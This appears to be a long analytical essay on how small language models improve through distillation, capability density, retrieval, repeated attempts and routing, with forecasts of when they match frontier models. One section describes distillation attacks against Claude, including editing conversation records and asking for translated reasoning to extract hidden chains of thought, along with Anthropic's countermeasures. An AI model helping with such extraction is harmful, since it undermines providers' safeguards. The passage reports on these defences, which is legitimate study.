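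The same episode supports a gloomier interpretation, in which distillation can keep the lag short but can't remove it. The teacher has to exist before the student can be trained, and the frontier has advanced by the time the student is ready. The capacity gap also means that the smallest models may benefit less and less as teachers improve.

Students sometimes overtake their teachers, but mainly when the student is larger. In the experiments by Bao and colleagues, every student larger than its teacher overtook it, and the 14-billion-parameter student reached 77.7% even with the weakest teacher. This helps frontier companies at least as much as small developers, since a frontier company could run reinforcement learning cheaply on a small model and distil the result into a large one. To overtake a frontier teacher, a small model would need something besides distillation, such as reinforcement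 learning of its own or the private labels that give specialised models their advantage.

Models that fit on a gaming card have stayed roughly nine months behind the frontier on average, even as the frontier sped up. That would be surprising if they gained nothing from its advances, so the lag fits the optimistic account better. But they have not closed the score gap, which fits the pessimistic account, and experiments on very small student models give a reason to expect that distillation alone won't close it.

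Nobody knows how much of the small models' record depends on teacher models, because no developer has published the same series of models trained with and without them. *Scale or Reason?* describes distillation as the standard way to train small reasoning models at DeepSeek, Alibaba and Mistral, so the record probably depends heavily on teachers. Distillation added 2 points in one of the two direct comparisons and 13 in the other.

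Many of those teachers belong to the same company as the student. Anthropic notes that frontier companies routinely distil their own large models into cheaper ones. Restrictions on outsiders don't affect this practice. It is harder to tell how far the large open models that teach small ones depend on American closed models. In *Open models in perpetual catch-up*, Lambert (2026) thinks that constant distillation of closed models probably explains a large part of how open models keep up, but that it matters less now that reinforcement learning contributes more to models' abilities.

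The American security agencies NSA, CISA and FBI go further in a joint advisory of September 2026. They call distillation the core of six Chinese companies' development strategy and allege that Moonshot used a significant amount of data from Claude Fable 5 to train Kimi K3. Their list of models that DeepSeek supposedly used for R1 and V3 includes GPT-5, which is puzzling because GPT-5 came out seven months after R1. The agencies may mean later updates, but they don't say so. They also published no estimate of how good the Chinese models would have been without the data.

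### When companies restrict access

In February 2026, Anthropic accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of conducting more than 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. Anthropic's *Strengthening our defenses against distillation attacks* (2026) reports that by October the company had cut the data distillers harvest by around 90 to 99%.

These defences mainly protect Claude's reasoning. 许 reports in *Anthropic公布反蒸馏进展*, a Chinese news article, that new accounts can no longer edit the record of a conversation with the latest models, which had been a way to extract hidden reasoning. A filter blocks requests such as asking Claude to translate its earlier reasoning into another language. Since late September, Anthropic has also charged for blocked requests, to make repeated attempts expensive. It says that turning distillers away has cost it meaningful revenue.

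Anthropic also compared training a student on a model's full reasoning with training it on summaries. A student trained on the full reasoning of Claude Opus 4.8 solved 80.4% of the software faults in SWE-bench Verified, and one trained on summaries of that reasoning solved 71.8%, 许 reports. Hiding the full reasoning raised the failure rate from 19.6% to 28.2%, or by almost half. The student trained on summaries still did well, but without its score before distillation, we can't tell how much it learned from them.

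A 90% cut may also be less damaging than it sounds. Ten per cent of 16 million exchanges is 1.6 million, twice the 800,000 examples that DeepSeek used for its R1 students, while 1% is 160,000, a fifth of DeepSeek's total. This comparison is rough, because Anthropic's percentages refer to reasoning data and a long programming task takes many exchanges. Even so, a distiller could have enough data after a 90% cut but not after a 99% cut.

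Companies can also make the text less useful to a student. The American agencies recommend subtly altering the responses to suspected distillers. *Hiding in Plain Sight* (Hartman, 2026) reports that existing techniques for this tend to leave repetitions and broken sentences, which annoy honest users and help distillers filter out the altered text. Hartman instead changes only the few sentences that most influence the final answer, and found that this consistently hindered students with 1 to 3 billion parameters without making the teacher less accurate.

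None of this stops a developer from buying other people's conversations with a closed model. In *US frontier AI companies warn authorities over sophisticated distillation attacks*, Martindale (2026) considers this route much harder to block. Distillers can also move to whichever company has the weakest defences, as Anthropic acknowledges. The weights of large open models are already public, and the best of these models are well ahead of the best small ones. Small models therefore have a stronger teacher that no American company can withdraw. Its public weights also give developers its full output probabilities, which on-policy distillation needs and closed companies seldom sell.

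Restrictions would therefore affect small models late and indirectly, by slowing the large open models they are distilled from. Kimi K3.1 Pro was still close behind the frontier when it came out in November, but Moonshot could have gathered its training data before Anthropic's defences took effect. The large open models of 2027 will be a better test of whether restrictions slow open models down.

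## What fits in few parameters, and what lookup and extra attempts add

In this section, a "small" model is one with few parameters. Distillation can pass on only what the small model has room for. Newer models are much better at reasoning and programming than older models of the same size, but hardly any better at recalling obscure facts. A small model can partly compensate for its limits by looking facts up, trying a problem several times or passing hard cases to a larger model.

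### Capability density

*Densing Law of LLMs* (Xiao, Cai and colleagues, December 2024), from Tsinghua University and the Chinese company ModelBest, proposes a measure of how much ability a model gets from each parameter. It defines a model's effective size as the number of parameters a reference model would need to reach the same score, and its capability density as effective size divided by actual size. A 4-billion-parameter model that scores as well as a 12-billion-parameter reference model has a density of 3.

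To get a reference, they trained a series of very small models, with 5 million to 828 million parameters, and fitted a scaling law:

loss = aN^(−α) + bD^(−β)

N is the number of parameters, D is the number of training tokens, and the other letters are constants. The loss here measures how well a model predicts the correct answers to test questions. A second, S-shaped curve converts loss into a test score. Models this small mostly guess, so the researchers fitted that curve to larger ones. They find a model's effective size by working backwards from its score to a loss, and from the loss to N, assuming the reference model trains on 1 trillion tokens.

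The researchers measured the density of 29 open models using five tests of academic knowledge, logic, mathematics and programming. Llama 1, from February 2023, had a density below 0.1, and the densest models of 2024 reached about 3. The record density doubled roughly every 3.3 months. A later version in *Nature Machine Intelligence* covers 51 models up to April 2025 and puts the doubling time at 3.5 months, according to Tsinghua University's *Sun Maosong's team proposes "Densing Law"*. At that rate, a new model with 7 billion parameters would match a 70-billion-parameter model from about a year earlier.

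The doubling time depends on the reference models. For models of a given size, it is proportional to the exponent α. If α were 0.4 instead of 0.3, the same improvement in loss would imply a doubling time of 4.4 months instead of 3.3. Some effective sizes are also extrapolated far beyond the reference models. A density of 3 gives Google's Gemma 2 9B an effective size of 27 billion parameters, about 33 times the size of the largest reference model.

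The formula becomes unstable for models trained on a lot of text. The term bD^(−β) is the lowest loss a reference model of any size could reach with 1 trillion tokens, but Meta trained Llama 3 on 15 trillion. A model with a loss below this minimum would have no effective size, and a tiny improvement in score would greatly increase the density of a model just above it.

Xiao and colleagues expect other benchmarks to give somewhat different rates. They also acknowledge that some developers train models on material resembling test questions, which inflates density. Their evaluation leaves out retrieval and long reasoning.

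Density can rise without any new way of packing ability into parameters. Xiao and colleagues attribute much of the growth to more and better training text, and Llama 3 had over ten times as much as Llama 1. For a model of fixed size, ten times the text means ten times the training compute. *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities* (Zhang, Jin and colleagues, 2026) used thousands of models from 2022 to 2026 to estimate the highest scores developers could expect from a given amount of pretraining compute. On four of six benchmarks, limits fitted to earlier models still held for later ones, but in mathematical reasoning the limit kept rising. This suggests that small models have improved on many tests largely because developers trained them for longer, while in mathematics the methods improved as well.

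### How many facts fit

A model that has learned to multiply can multiply numbers it has never seen, but learning one person's birthday doesn't reveal anyone else's, so it has to store each fact of this kind separately. Storage is measured in bits. One bit is the information in the answer to a yes-or-no question when both answers are equally likely.

Allen-Zhu and Li (2024), in *Physics of Language Models*, measured this storage with invented biographies. Each person had a randomly chosen birth date, birthplace, university, subject and employer, so the researchers knew exactly how much information the text contained. A birth date chosen from 67,200 possibilities carries 16 bits, and all of a person's details together carry about 47. After training, models of many sizes and designs had stored about 2 bits per parameter.

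*How much do language models memorize?* (Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues, 2025) reports a higher figure, 3.6 bits per parameter, from models trained on random tokens. Such text has no patterns to learn, so any improvement in prediction must come from memory. The researchers measured memorization by how many fewer bits it takes to encode the text with the model's help. As they added text, total memorization stopped rising at a level roughly proportional to the number of parameters. They measured this capacity in models with at most 7 million parameters, so applying it to one with 7 billion is a thousandfold extrapolation.

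| Kind of material | Bits per parameter | Total for 7 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|
| Random tokens | 3.6 | 25 billion bits |
| Facts seen 1,000 times in training | 2 | 14 billion bits |
| Facts seen 100 times in training | 1 | 7 billion bits |
| As in the second row, with parameters then rounded to 4 bits | 0.7 | 4.9 billion bits |

Fourteen billion bits would hold nearly 300 million of the invented biographies, not counting the names. Allen-Zhu and Li believe that is more than all the knowledge in the English Wikipedia and English textbooks, which they put at 20.5 billion words. That assumes the text contains less than 0.7 bits of distinct knowledge per word, which is an estimate.

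Real models store far less than 2 bits of knowledge per parameter because the web repeats few facts a thousand times and contains a lot of useless text. When seven-eighths of the training tokens were junk, a model that saw each useful fact 100 times stored only a twentieth as much useful knowledge as it would have without the junk. Putting a special marker before the useful text, similar to naming its source, shrank the reduction from twentyfold to twofold. Better-organised training data could therefore help small models remember more, even if the 2-bit limit doesn't change.

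Epoch AI's limit of 28 billion parameters for the RTX 4090, a gaming card, assumes 4-bit rounding. At 0.7 bits per parameter, a model of that size would hold about 20 billion bits of facts. Rounding to 8 bits lost no knowledge in Allen-Zhu and Li's experiment, so a model with 14 billion parameters at 8 bits would hold 28 billion bits in the same memory. But they tested only one rounding method, and newer ones may lose less.

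### The knowledge probes

If facts take up a fixed amount of space, density should grow much more slowly for facts than for reasoning. Bojie Li, chief scientist of the start-up Pine AI, tested this in *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (2026) with 1,400 questions whose answers a model can't deduce, such as the year a museum opened or the research field of a little-known computer scientist. Li sorted the questions into seven levels of obscurity using six models of increasing size. For example, a question belongs to the third level if a 32-billion-parameter model answers it correctly and a 7.6-billion-parameter model doesn't.

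Among 93 open models with 135 million to 1.6 trillion parameters, accuracy rose by 15.9 percentage points with each tenfold increase in size. On the fitted line, a model with 7 billion parameters gets about 38% and one with a trillion about 72%. Some of this regularity comes from the design, because Li selected questions that larger models could answer and smaller ones couldn't. But scores on SimpleQA, a separate factual test, also followed size closely in the ten models whose developers had published them.

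Li then added each model's release date to the calculation:

accuracy = β₀ + β₁ log₁₀(N) + β₂ × months

The fitted β₁ was 0.149, so doubling the parameters adds about 4.5 points. If density doubled every 3.5 months, newer models of the same size should gain 4.5 points in that time, or 1.29 points a month. The measured trend across 100 models was 0.13 points a month, with a 95% interval from −0.04 to 0.33. At the central estimate, factual density would take almost three years to double, and even at the top of the interval it would take 14 months.

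Tests that require more reasoning show much faster progress at a fixed size.

| Test | Points gained per month at a fixed size |
|---|---|
| GPQA Diamond, graduate-level science | 1.99 |
| MMLU-Pro, harder academic questions | 0.82 |
| MMLU, academic questions | 0.58 |
| Li's questions, obscure facts | 0.13 |
| SimpleQA, short factual questions | 0.03 |

The paper drew attention mainly for using the same questions to estimate the size of closed models, but those estimates have held up badly. In *sanity checking incompressible knowledge probes*, Sturb and LawrenceC (2026) reran the analysis and flagged 9.4% of the questions as ambiguous or wrong, including one about the founding date of Oxford University, which has several defensible answers. They also found that the code handled negative scores differently from the paper's description. Correcting both problems lowered the estimate for GPT-5.5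 from 9.7 trillion parameters to 1.5 trillion. Li replied that AI agents had helped produce the whole project in about four days, and that it could not yet reliably estimate the size of closed models.

The time trend stayed flat, within 0.004 of zero, in all their checks. They allowed for differences between developers and between model families, removed the models Li had used to sort the questions, and tried both ways of scoring. The trend was −0.0010 a month in the April 2026 version of the paper and is +0.0013 in Li's revised version, which uses new scoring and more models.

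Li says this falsifies the Densing Law, but Sturb and LawrenceC point out that it does so only for obscure facts, which the law was never meant to cover. Li built the questions to isolate facts from reasoning, so they can't show whether density in reasoning is growing, and the GPQA Diamond scores suggest that it is. Sturb and LawrenceC have other doubts about the law, partly because it relies on tiny in-house reference models and counts parameters instead of compute.

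Developers' priorities could also explain part of the flat trend. A commenter on the LessWrong post doubted that training models on very obscure facts is worthwhile when synthetic data and reinforcement learning can teach them more useful things. If so, a company that wanted a small model that stored more facts could probably build one, up to the storage limit.

Under current practice, though, models' factual knowledge grows slowly as hardware improves. Going from the 28 billion parameters that fit on an RTX 4090 to the 40 billion that fit on an RTX 5090 raises the score on Li's test by only about 2.5 points. Sparse models have an advantage if memory is plentiful, because their knowledge depends more on their total parameters than on the few they use for each token.

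### Looking facts up

A model doesn't have to store facts in its parameters if it can look them up. In retrieval, software searches a collection of documents and adds the relevant passages to the prompt. The English Wikipedia has about 4.5 billion words, or very roughly 27 gigabytes of plain text. That fits in a phone's storage, which is far cheaper than the fast memory a model needs to run.

Retrieval is most useful when the question names the thing to look up, such as the year a particular museum opened, because the question is then already a good search query. Li cites a 2023 study by Mallen and colleagues in which models were unreliable on less popular facts and retrieval worked for facts they could not recall. Most of Li's own questions name a person, place or institution, so a good search tool could probably close much of the gap for a small model. The storage limit therefore matters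 less than the test scores suggest for an assistant that answers factual questions online.

The system also has to recognise when it needs to search. When Google's smaller Gemma models didn't answer the hardest questions correctly, they gave a wrong answer 89 to 97% of the time and otherwise admitted they didn't know. Software that searched only when such a model admitted ignorance would miss about nine in ten of the cases that needed a search. The small versions of GPT-5 gave a wrong answer in only 3 to 4% of such cases, so developers can train a small model to admit when it doesn't know.

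Models often lack particular facts about even famous subjects. For places and institutions with articles in at least 16 language editions of Wikipedia, models correctly answered 73% of questions about the name but only 47% of questions about the founding year. Many texts mention a famous bridge without saying when it opened. A cautious system would therefore look up dates and figures even for well-known subjects.

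After a successful search, the model still has to use what it found. Kaliaperumal reports that OpenAI's cheap GPT-5.6 Luna scored 41.3% on MRCR, a test of recalling details from very long texts, while GPT-5.5 scored 81.5%. Luna's size is secret, so this is evidence about cheap models, but not necessarily small ones. The gap suggests giving such a model a few well-chosen paragraphs instead of a whole archive.

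Retrieval helps less when nothing in the question points to the missing fact. For example, if a program depends on a function with a known security flaw that the user doesn't mention, a model that hasn't already learned about the flaw may not search for it. The same problem arises when a task draws on many pieces of background knowledge at once. In the smart-home study, GPT-4o beat a fine-tuned T5 when neither was given background material, and in the terrorism study, earlier training on texts about conflict helped most with rare types of attack. Neither study compared a small model that used retrieval with a large one that didn't, which would best test how far lookup can replace size.

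### Trying many times

A small model can also use more computing on each problem, by reasoning for longer or by making several attempts. This helps little when the model lacks the facts it needs. In 30 pairs of models that Li tested with and without extended reasoning, reasoning raised accuracy by 2.3 points on average and gave no benefit on the most obscure questions. Reasoning can help a model recall a fact it partly remembers, but it can't supply a fact, such as a founding date, that the model never stored.

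Repeated attempts help more when a model can solve a problem but does so unreliably. If each attempt succeeds with probability p, and attempts are independent, the chance that at least one of k attempts succeeds is

1 − (1 − p)^k

With a 5% chance of success per attempt, 32 attempts give an 81% chance of at least one success, but extra attempts don't help if the chance is zero.

*Blind Spots* (Suvarna, Desai and Elgohary, 2026) measured this on terminal tasks, in which an agent types commands to configure software, repair code or process data. It compared two models with 9 billion parameters, Qwen3.5-9B and Tmax-9B, with GLM-5.2, a much larger open model that stood in for the frontier. Tmax-9B is Qwen3.5-9B with further training on terminal tasks. Each model attempted every task 32 times, each time from a fresh copy of the system, and an automatic check graded the results.

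On TBLite, a set of 100 tasks, GLM-5.2 succeeded in 72.8% of single attempts and Tmax-9B in 55.1%, a gap of 17.7 points. When a task counted as solved if any of 32 attempts succeeded, the scores rose to 92.0% and 84.0%, and the gap shrank to 8.0 points. On the harder Terminal-Bench 2.1, Tmax-9B scored 31.5% with one attempt and 61.8% with 32, about the same as GLM-5.2 with one. The best systems on that benchmark's leaderboard reach 87.4%, so Tmax-9B is further behind the frontier than it is behind GLM-5.2.

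Specialised training had an effect similar to that of distillation in small mathematics models. On TBLite, it raised single-attempt success from 42.0% for Qwen3.5-9B to 55.1% for Tmax-9B. With 32 attempts, however, the untuned Qwen model solved 85.0%, slightly more than Tmax-9B. The training mostly made the model more reliable on tasks it could already solve occasionally. It may also have enabled the model to solve some new tasks on the harder benchmark, where Tmax-9B was still almost 6 points ahead with 32 attempts.

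Thirty-two attempts by a 9-billion-parameter model take about as much arithmetic as one attempt of the same length by a model that uses 288 billion parameters per token. A sparse frontier model that uses 40 billion parameters per token would need far less for one attempt. Running a small model many times therefore saves memory and lets people work on their own computers, but it doesn't necessarily save computation.

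### Recognising the right answer

Making 32 attempts helps only if someone can tell which ones worked. Programmers can often run tests, but many jobs have no such check, so a model has to choose. Suvarna and colleagues gave each model the same 32 attempts by Qwen3.5-9B and had it score them one at a time. The table shows how often the top-scoring attempt was correct.

| How the attempt was chosen | TBLite | Terminal-Bench 2.1 |
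|---|---|---|
| At random | 42.0% | 21.6% |
| By Qwen3.5-9B | 54.2% | 35.8% |
| By Tmax-9B | 55.4% | 37.2% |
| By GLM-5.2 | 64.6% | 44.0% |
| By a perfect judge | 85.0% | 56.2% |
| *GLM-5.2's own single attempt* | *72.8%* | *62.3%* |

When choosing among attempts on TBLite, GLM-5.2 recovered 53% of the difference between random and perfect choice, while the small models recovered 28 to 31%. Qwen3.5-9B, picking the best of its own 32 attempts, still scored almost 19 points below a single attempt by GLM-5.2. Having GLM-5.2 judge the small model's attempts also worked less well than having it do the task itself. Using attempts by the stronger Tmax-9B would give a better result, perhaps close to GLM-5.2's own on TBLite, but GLM-5.2 would still have to read up to 32 long records in place of making one attempt.

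On one task, Qwen3.5-9B succeeded in 1 of 32 attempts but judged 31 of them successful. It selected the correct attempt 3% of the time, no better than picking at random. GLM-5.2, given the same 32 attempts, selected the correct one every time.

The judges in this experiment only read the record of each attempt. Suvarna and colleagues suggest letting them write and run tests on the finished system, which might help small models considerably. With a reliable automatic check, the small model Tmax-9B already scores 84.0% on TBLite, compared with 72.8% for GLM-5.2 on a single attempt.

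When answers are short, choosing the most common of several answers can replace a judge, but it captures only part of the benefit of extra attempts. Kaliaperumal tested a Qwen model with 1.5 billion parameters on 100 school mathematics problems. It solved 58 with a single answer and 62 when the most common of four sampled answers was used, a difference that could be due to chance. At least one of the four answers was right on 79 problems.

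### Passing hard cases to a larger model

Instead of trying again, a system can hand a difficult request to a larger model, which engineers call routing. Suppose every request goes to the small model first. If the small model costs c per request and the large one costs 1, and a share q of requests goes on to the large model, the average cost is

c + q

If every request goes first to a small model that costs a twentieth as much as the large one, passing 30% of them on to the large model brings the bill to 35% of the cost of using the large model alone. To save 90%, the system could pass on only 5%. ByteByteGo (2026), in *How Smart Model Routing Can Cut LLM Costs by 10X*, cautions that the saving depends on the mix of requests, the price difference and the quality of the router.

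The router must detect when the small model is likely to fail. Suppose the small model solves 55% of tasks and the large one can solve 60% of the rest. A perfect router would send the large model only the 45% that the small one fails, and the pair would solve 82% of all tasks. If the router detected only half of those failures, the pair would solve 68.5%. GLM-5.2 alone solves 72.8% of TBLite, so the pair would beat it with the perfect router but not with the weaker one.

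Small models are poor at making this decision themselves. Suvarna and colleagues asked each model to estimate its chance of success before it started a task. On TBLite, the estimates were too high by an average of 13 percentage points for GLM-5.2, 22 for Tmax-9B and 38 for Qwen3.5-9B. Qwen3.5-9B estimated an 88% chance of success on one task, then failed all 32 attempts.

Agreement between repeated answers may be a better sign of correctness than the model's stated confidence. Kaliaperumal used it, along with clues such as answer length, to rank the mathematics results. Of the 50 answers ranked most reliable, 47 were correct, compared with 15 of the other 50. If a system kept the first 50 answers and sent the remaining problems to a larger model that got 95% of them right, the total would be about 94 or 95 out of 100. With four sampled answers per problem, each at a twentieth of the large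 model's price, this would cost about 70% as much as using the large model throughout. Kaliaperumal designed the ranking after seeing the results, so it needs testing on new problems.

Handing work to a larger model is more expensive in the middle of a long task, because the larger model has to read everything that came before. At every step, an agent sends the model its instructions, the conversation so far and the latest results. Mane (2026), in *How to cut the cost of running AI agents*, cites an estimate that this input accounts for about 85% of the cost of a typical session. Mane therefore assigns each step to one of three tiers of model according to the kind of work, with one tier running on a desktop machine. Routing each step in advance also avoids paying for a failed attempt by the small model.

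Reported savings vary widely. In *Matching a Frontier Model at 7% of the Inference Cost*, Nambiar (2026) adapted the instructions to each model on a banking benchmark and, in one set-up, sent difficult situations to a larger model. The better instructions may account for much of the saving. The reported costs exclude developers' time, and the method needs a way to tell successful runs from failed ones.

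At the other extreme, Kaliaperumal considered a router that chooses among six models from leading companies, picking the cheapest one within a point of the best on each benchmark. It would cost 95% as much as always using the best model for each benchmark, because OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol usually won by a wide margin where it came first. Routing saves a lot of money only when a cheap model can handle most of the tasks.

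## Why the trajectory is hard to forecast

Most forecasts about small models depend on how quickly developers can fit the same ability into fewer parameters. Estimates of that speed differ so much that the same event could be two years away, seven years away or out of reach. "Small" here means having few parameters, except where a forecast defines it by a hardware limit.

### One forecast, several dates

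Suppose the question is when a model with 10 billion parameters will match a particular model with a trillion. If the number of parameters needed for a given ability halves every h months, the wait is

wait = h × log₂(size of the large model / size of the small model)

The large model is 100 times the size of the small one, so the wait is 6.6 halving periods. Amazon's Ergo is a convenient target because its size is public, at about 1.1 trillion parameters. According to Raschka, its weights came out on 1 December 2026, so the dates below count from then.

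| Months per halving | Source of the rate | Wait | Date |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3.3 | The density trend of Xiao and colleagues | 22 months | Autumn 2028 |
| 6 | Hypothetical | 40 months | Spring 2030 |
| 12 | Hypothetical | 80 months | Summer 2033 |
| 35 | Li's central estimate for obscure facts | 19 years | 2046 |
| No halving | Also within Li's range for facts | No end | Never |

The formula assumes that the large model used its parameters as efficiently as any model of its time. If Amazon used twice as many as it needed, getting down to the small model's size takes one fewer halving. Such excess may explain why compression appears much faster in some real pairs of models than the density trend suggests.

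| Large model | Small model | Measure | Size ratio | Months apart | Months per halving |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4, June 2023 version | Llama 3 8B | GPQA Diamond: 31% and 30% | 225 | 10 | 1.3 |
| gpt-oss-120b | Qwen3.5-9B | Artificial Analysis index: 33 and 32 | 13 | 7 | 1.9 |
| Qwen3.5-397B | Qwen3.6-27B | SWE-bench Verified: 76.2% and 77.2% | 15 | 2 to 3 | under 1 |

The GPT-4 pair comes from Epoch AI's data and relies on an outside estimate of 1.8 trillion parameters for GPT-4. *Two Years of Local AI on a Laptop* (2026) gives the gpt-oss-120b score, and Artificial Analysis' *Qwen3.5 small models* (2026) gives the Qwen3.5-9B score. The Decoder's *Qwen3.6-27B beats much larger predecessor on most coding benchmarks* reports Alibaba's own figures for the last pair.

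These pairs are a poor guide to the general rate because people notice a pair when the small model does well. GPQA Diamond offers four answers to each question, so guessing gives 25%, and scores of 30% and 31% are weak evidence of either model's ability. On LM Arena, the same Llama model was 50 points behind GPT-4, which means users would prefer GPT-4's answer about 57% of the time. No model under 10 billion parameters in Epoch AI's data had matched GPT-4 there by August 2025. *The Desktop Frontier* (Osman, 2026) reports that the 397-billion-parameter Qwen model also still wins several comparisons of knowledge and reasoning. The pairs do suggest that the rate for coding tests can be faster than one halving every 3.3 months.

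### Unknown sizes and unreleased models

The leading companies don't publish parameter counts. Epoch AI's comparison from August 2025 has 25 entries for frontier models but gives a size only for GPT-4. Outsiders can estimate a model's size from its price and speed, but Li puts the error at a factor of two or more. Li's own method, which infers size from how many obscure facts a model can reproduce, is accurate to within about a factor of three in either direction.

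A threefold error in a model's estimated size equals 1.6 halvings, so it shifts the forecast by 5 months in either direction if sizes halve every 3.3 months, and by 19 months if they halve every 12 months. Some errors are larger. The corrections that cut Li's estimate for GPT-5.5 from 9.7 trillion parameters to 1.5 trillion would make the forecast date 9 months earlier at the faster rate and 32 months earlier at the slower one.

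Small models can also go unrecognised when developers keep parameter counts secret. If OpenAI's cheap GPT-5.6 Luna had only 10 billion parameters, it would transform the record of what small models can do, but nobody outside OpenAI would know. A forecaster can avoid this problem by using only open models, as in the Ergo example, but the answer is then less interesting because Ergo was already 175 days behind the frontier when it came out.

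The strongest models may also exist for months before anyone outside the company can test them. Raschka points out that companies may have reached the scores in his comparison earlier with private models. If Anthropic had a model as good as Claude Fable 5.1 two months before releasing it, the best open model's lag on 3 December was five months rather than three. Such delays make a forecast about matching the best model in existence too early by an unknown amount, though they don't affect a forecast about matching a published score. A company can also distil an unreleased model into a small one, so small models may improve suddenly with no visible advance at the frontier.

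### What counts as small

According to Omdia, "small" has moved from the 100-million-parameter class to 7 to 14 billion parameters, a 70- to 140-fold increase. That is equivalent to six or seven halvings, as many as the whole forecast above requires. A prediction made years ago that small models would match a certain large one might therefore have come true only because the definition of "small" changed. Omdia also estimates that the largest models have grown by only about 5% a year since 2021, after growing more than a hundredfold in the previous two years. If the largest models stay the same size and the limit for a small one doubles from 10 to 20 billion parameters, the wait is one halving shorter.

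Sparse models make the size limit ambiguous even at a single point in time. *Intelligence per Watt* (2025), which found that local models could handle 71.3% of everyday requests, counts models with up to 20 billion active parameters as local. That includes Qwen3.5-397B, which uses 17 billion of its 397 billion parameters for each token, but not Qwen3.6-27B, which uses all 27 billion yet needs only about a fifteenth of the memory.

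A hardware limit avoids that problem but creates others. Edge0 (2026) says its 145-billion-parameter model runs on a laptop at more than 80 tokens a second, with peak memory use of 29 gigabytes. Fitting the whole model in that much memory would leave only 1.6 bits per parameter, so Edge0 must round the parameters very heavily or keep part of the model elsewhere. At the 4 bits per parameter that Epoch AI assumes, a 32-gigabyte card holds about 40 billion parameters. Software alone may therefore have raised the limit more than threefold, equivalent to almost two halvings.

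Any hardware limit also needs a minimum speed. In July 2026, Ferreira (2026), in *Colibrì proof-of-concept gains frontier-level 1.5-TB AI model*, described software that runs a 1.5-terabyte model slowly on a machine with 25 gigabytes of memory. Without a minimum speed, a frontier-level model could already "run" on a home computer. Forecasters have chosen different minimums: 2 tokens a second for a question about phones, 5 in *Two Years of Local AI on a Laptop* and 8 in *Is the Future of AI Local?*

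A minimum speed of 20 tokens a second on a laptop would exclude a dense 70-billion-parameter model but admit the larger gpt-oss-120b. A computer has to read every active parameter from memory for each token. At 4 bits, the 70-billion-parameter model takes up about 40 gigabytes, so a laptop that reads 546 gigabytes a second can produce at most 14 tokens a second, and 8 to 12 in practice. The sparse gpt-oss-120b reaches 40 to 60 because it reads only about 5 billion parameters for each token.

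### A short record with a break in it

Useful data on small models start in 2023, and reasoning models changed the trend less than two years later. In Epoch AI's data, the best model that could run on a gaming graphics card scored 26 on the Artificial Analysis index in September 2024. By March 2025, after the first small reasoning models had appeared, the top score was 48, and by the end of July it was 53. A forecast based on the months before March 2025 would have predicted gains of almost 4 points a month, while one based on the months after would have predicted about 1.

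Trends in the lag have also changed direction. *How far behind are open models?* shows open models' lag at its lowest in January 2025, and a line fitted to the data up to then would have projected that the gap would soon close.

The density trend also depends on increasing the amount of training text per parameter, which can't continue indefinitely. Epoch AI found that this amount has grown 3.1-fold each year since 2022 among open models. At that rate, it would rise eightfold in 22 months, which is conceivable, but about 1,900-fold in 80 months, which is not. The slower forecasts therefore extend well beyond the point where developers would need another source of progress, and nobody knows whether that progress would be faster or slower than it is now.

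### When the target moves

Changes in the frontier's speed don't directly affect when a small model will match Ergo, because Ergo's score is fixed. They matter a great deal if the question is when small models will match the best model of the day. The wait is then

wait = score gap / (small models' yearly gain − frontier's yearly gain)

On the Epoch Capabilities Index, the best models that fit on a gaming card rose from 122.4 in June 2024 to 145.0 in April 2026, or 12.5 points a year. The frontier has been rising 14 points a year, so at these rates small models would never catch up. If the frontier slowed to its earlier rate of 6 points a year and small models kept improving at 12.5, they would close the 13.5-point gap in about two years. But small models learn partly from frontier models, so a slower frontier might slow them too.

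Progress at the frontier sped up in September 2024, and OpenAI's loss began to fall much faster in early 2026, although the index stayed on its trend. *Meek Models* predicts that the gap will peak around 2027, but another change of pace could hide a turning point like that.

### Published forecasts

In June 2026, Pateder published one of the most specific forecasts, *Mythos-class models will diffuse throughout the world by 2029*, which estimates when a model at the level of Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 will run on an ordinary MacBook Air (Claude Mythos is another Anthropic model). Pateder extended the trend on the Artificial Analysis index, assumed that open models are about four months behind the frontier, and drew a separate line for models that fit on a laptop. The forecast is cautious because it leaves out any improvement in laptops. However, it covers only benchmark scores, and Pateder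 expects equal performance in real use to take another 6 to 12 months.

The four-month assumption has held up reasonably well, since Raschka measured a lag of three months in December and Epoch AI measured six to seven months for hacking skills. But those figures are for very large open models, and the most recent lag for a model on a gaming card was twelve months. Claude Fable 5 came out in June 2026, so a gaming card should be able to run an equally capable model around June 2027. A cheap laptop might hold 10 billion parameters, a quarter of the card's 40 billion, so the model's size would have to halve twice more. That would take between 7 and 24 months, so the laptop would get there between early 2028 and mid-2029, and up to a year later in real use. Pateder's date of 2029 is in the middle of that range.

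Osman, who founded a company that helps customers run models on their own hardware, forecast in mid-2026 that a model running on a 32-gigabyte RTX 5090 would match GLM-5.2 in about 18 months. GLM-5.2 has 744 billion parameters and the card can hold about 40 billion, so the number of parameters needed for the same performance would have to halve 4.2 times. That allows 4.3 months per halving, not much slower than the density trend's 3.3, though Osman calls the estimate conservative. At six months per halving the wait would be 25 months, and at twelve it would be over four years.

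The Epoch Capabilities Index suggests an earlier date. In April 2026, the best model that could run on a gaming card was 5.8 points behind GLM-5.1, the predecessor of GLM-5.2. Small models were gaining about a point a month, so they would have needed roughly six months to match it. One method implies months where another can imply years, largely because an almost twentyfold difference in size corresponded to so few points on the index. Nobody can yet say which estimate was closer, because the index has no small-model scores after April.

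*Two Years of Local AI on a Laptop* tracks the best open model that runs on a laptop with 128 gigabytes of memory, the most Apple offered. Its score on the Artificial Analysis index rose from 10 in May 2024 to 47 in May 2026, doubling every 10.7 months. The article forecasts a score of about 75 by May 2027, but continuing at that doubling rate would give 102, while a straight line through the same two scores would give 66. Even 66 would be slightly above the 65 that Claude Fable 5.2, the best model on the index, scored in November 2026. A model running on a laptop would have to match Fable's score within six months, which is faster than small models have usually caught up with the best models.

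The series also shows that a careful forecast can be badly wrong. The best score on the laptop was 16 in October 2024 and no higher in the article's data for March 2025. Extending the growth up to March 2025 would have given a forecast of 31 for May 2026, but the actual score was 47. The article attributes most of the difference to sparse models and better reasoning training. The laptop scores are slightly too high because Artificial Analysis tested the models at full precision. The article estimates that ordinary 4-bit rounding lowers scores by 1 to 3 points, and the top model needed heavier rounding than that to run on the laptop.

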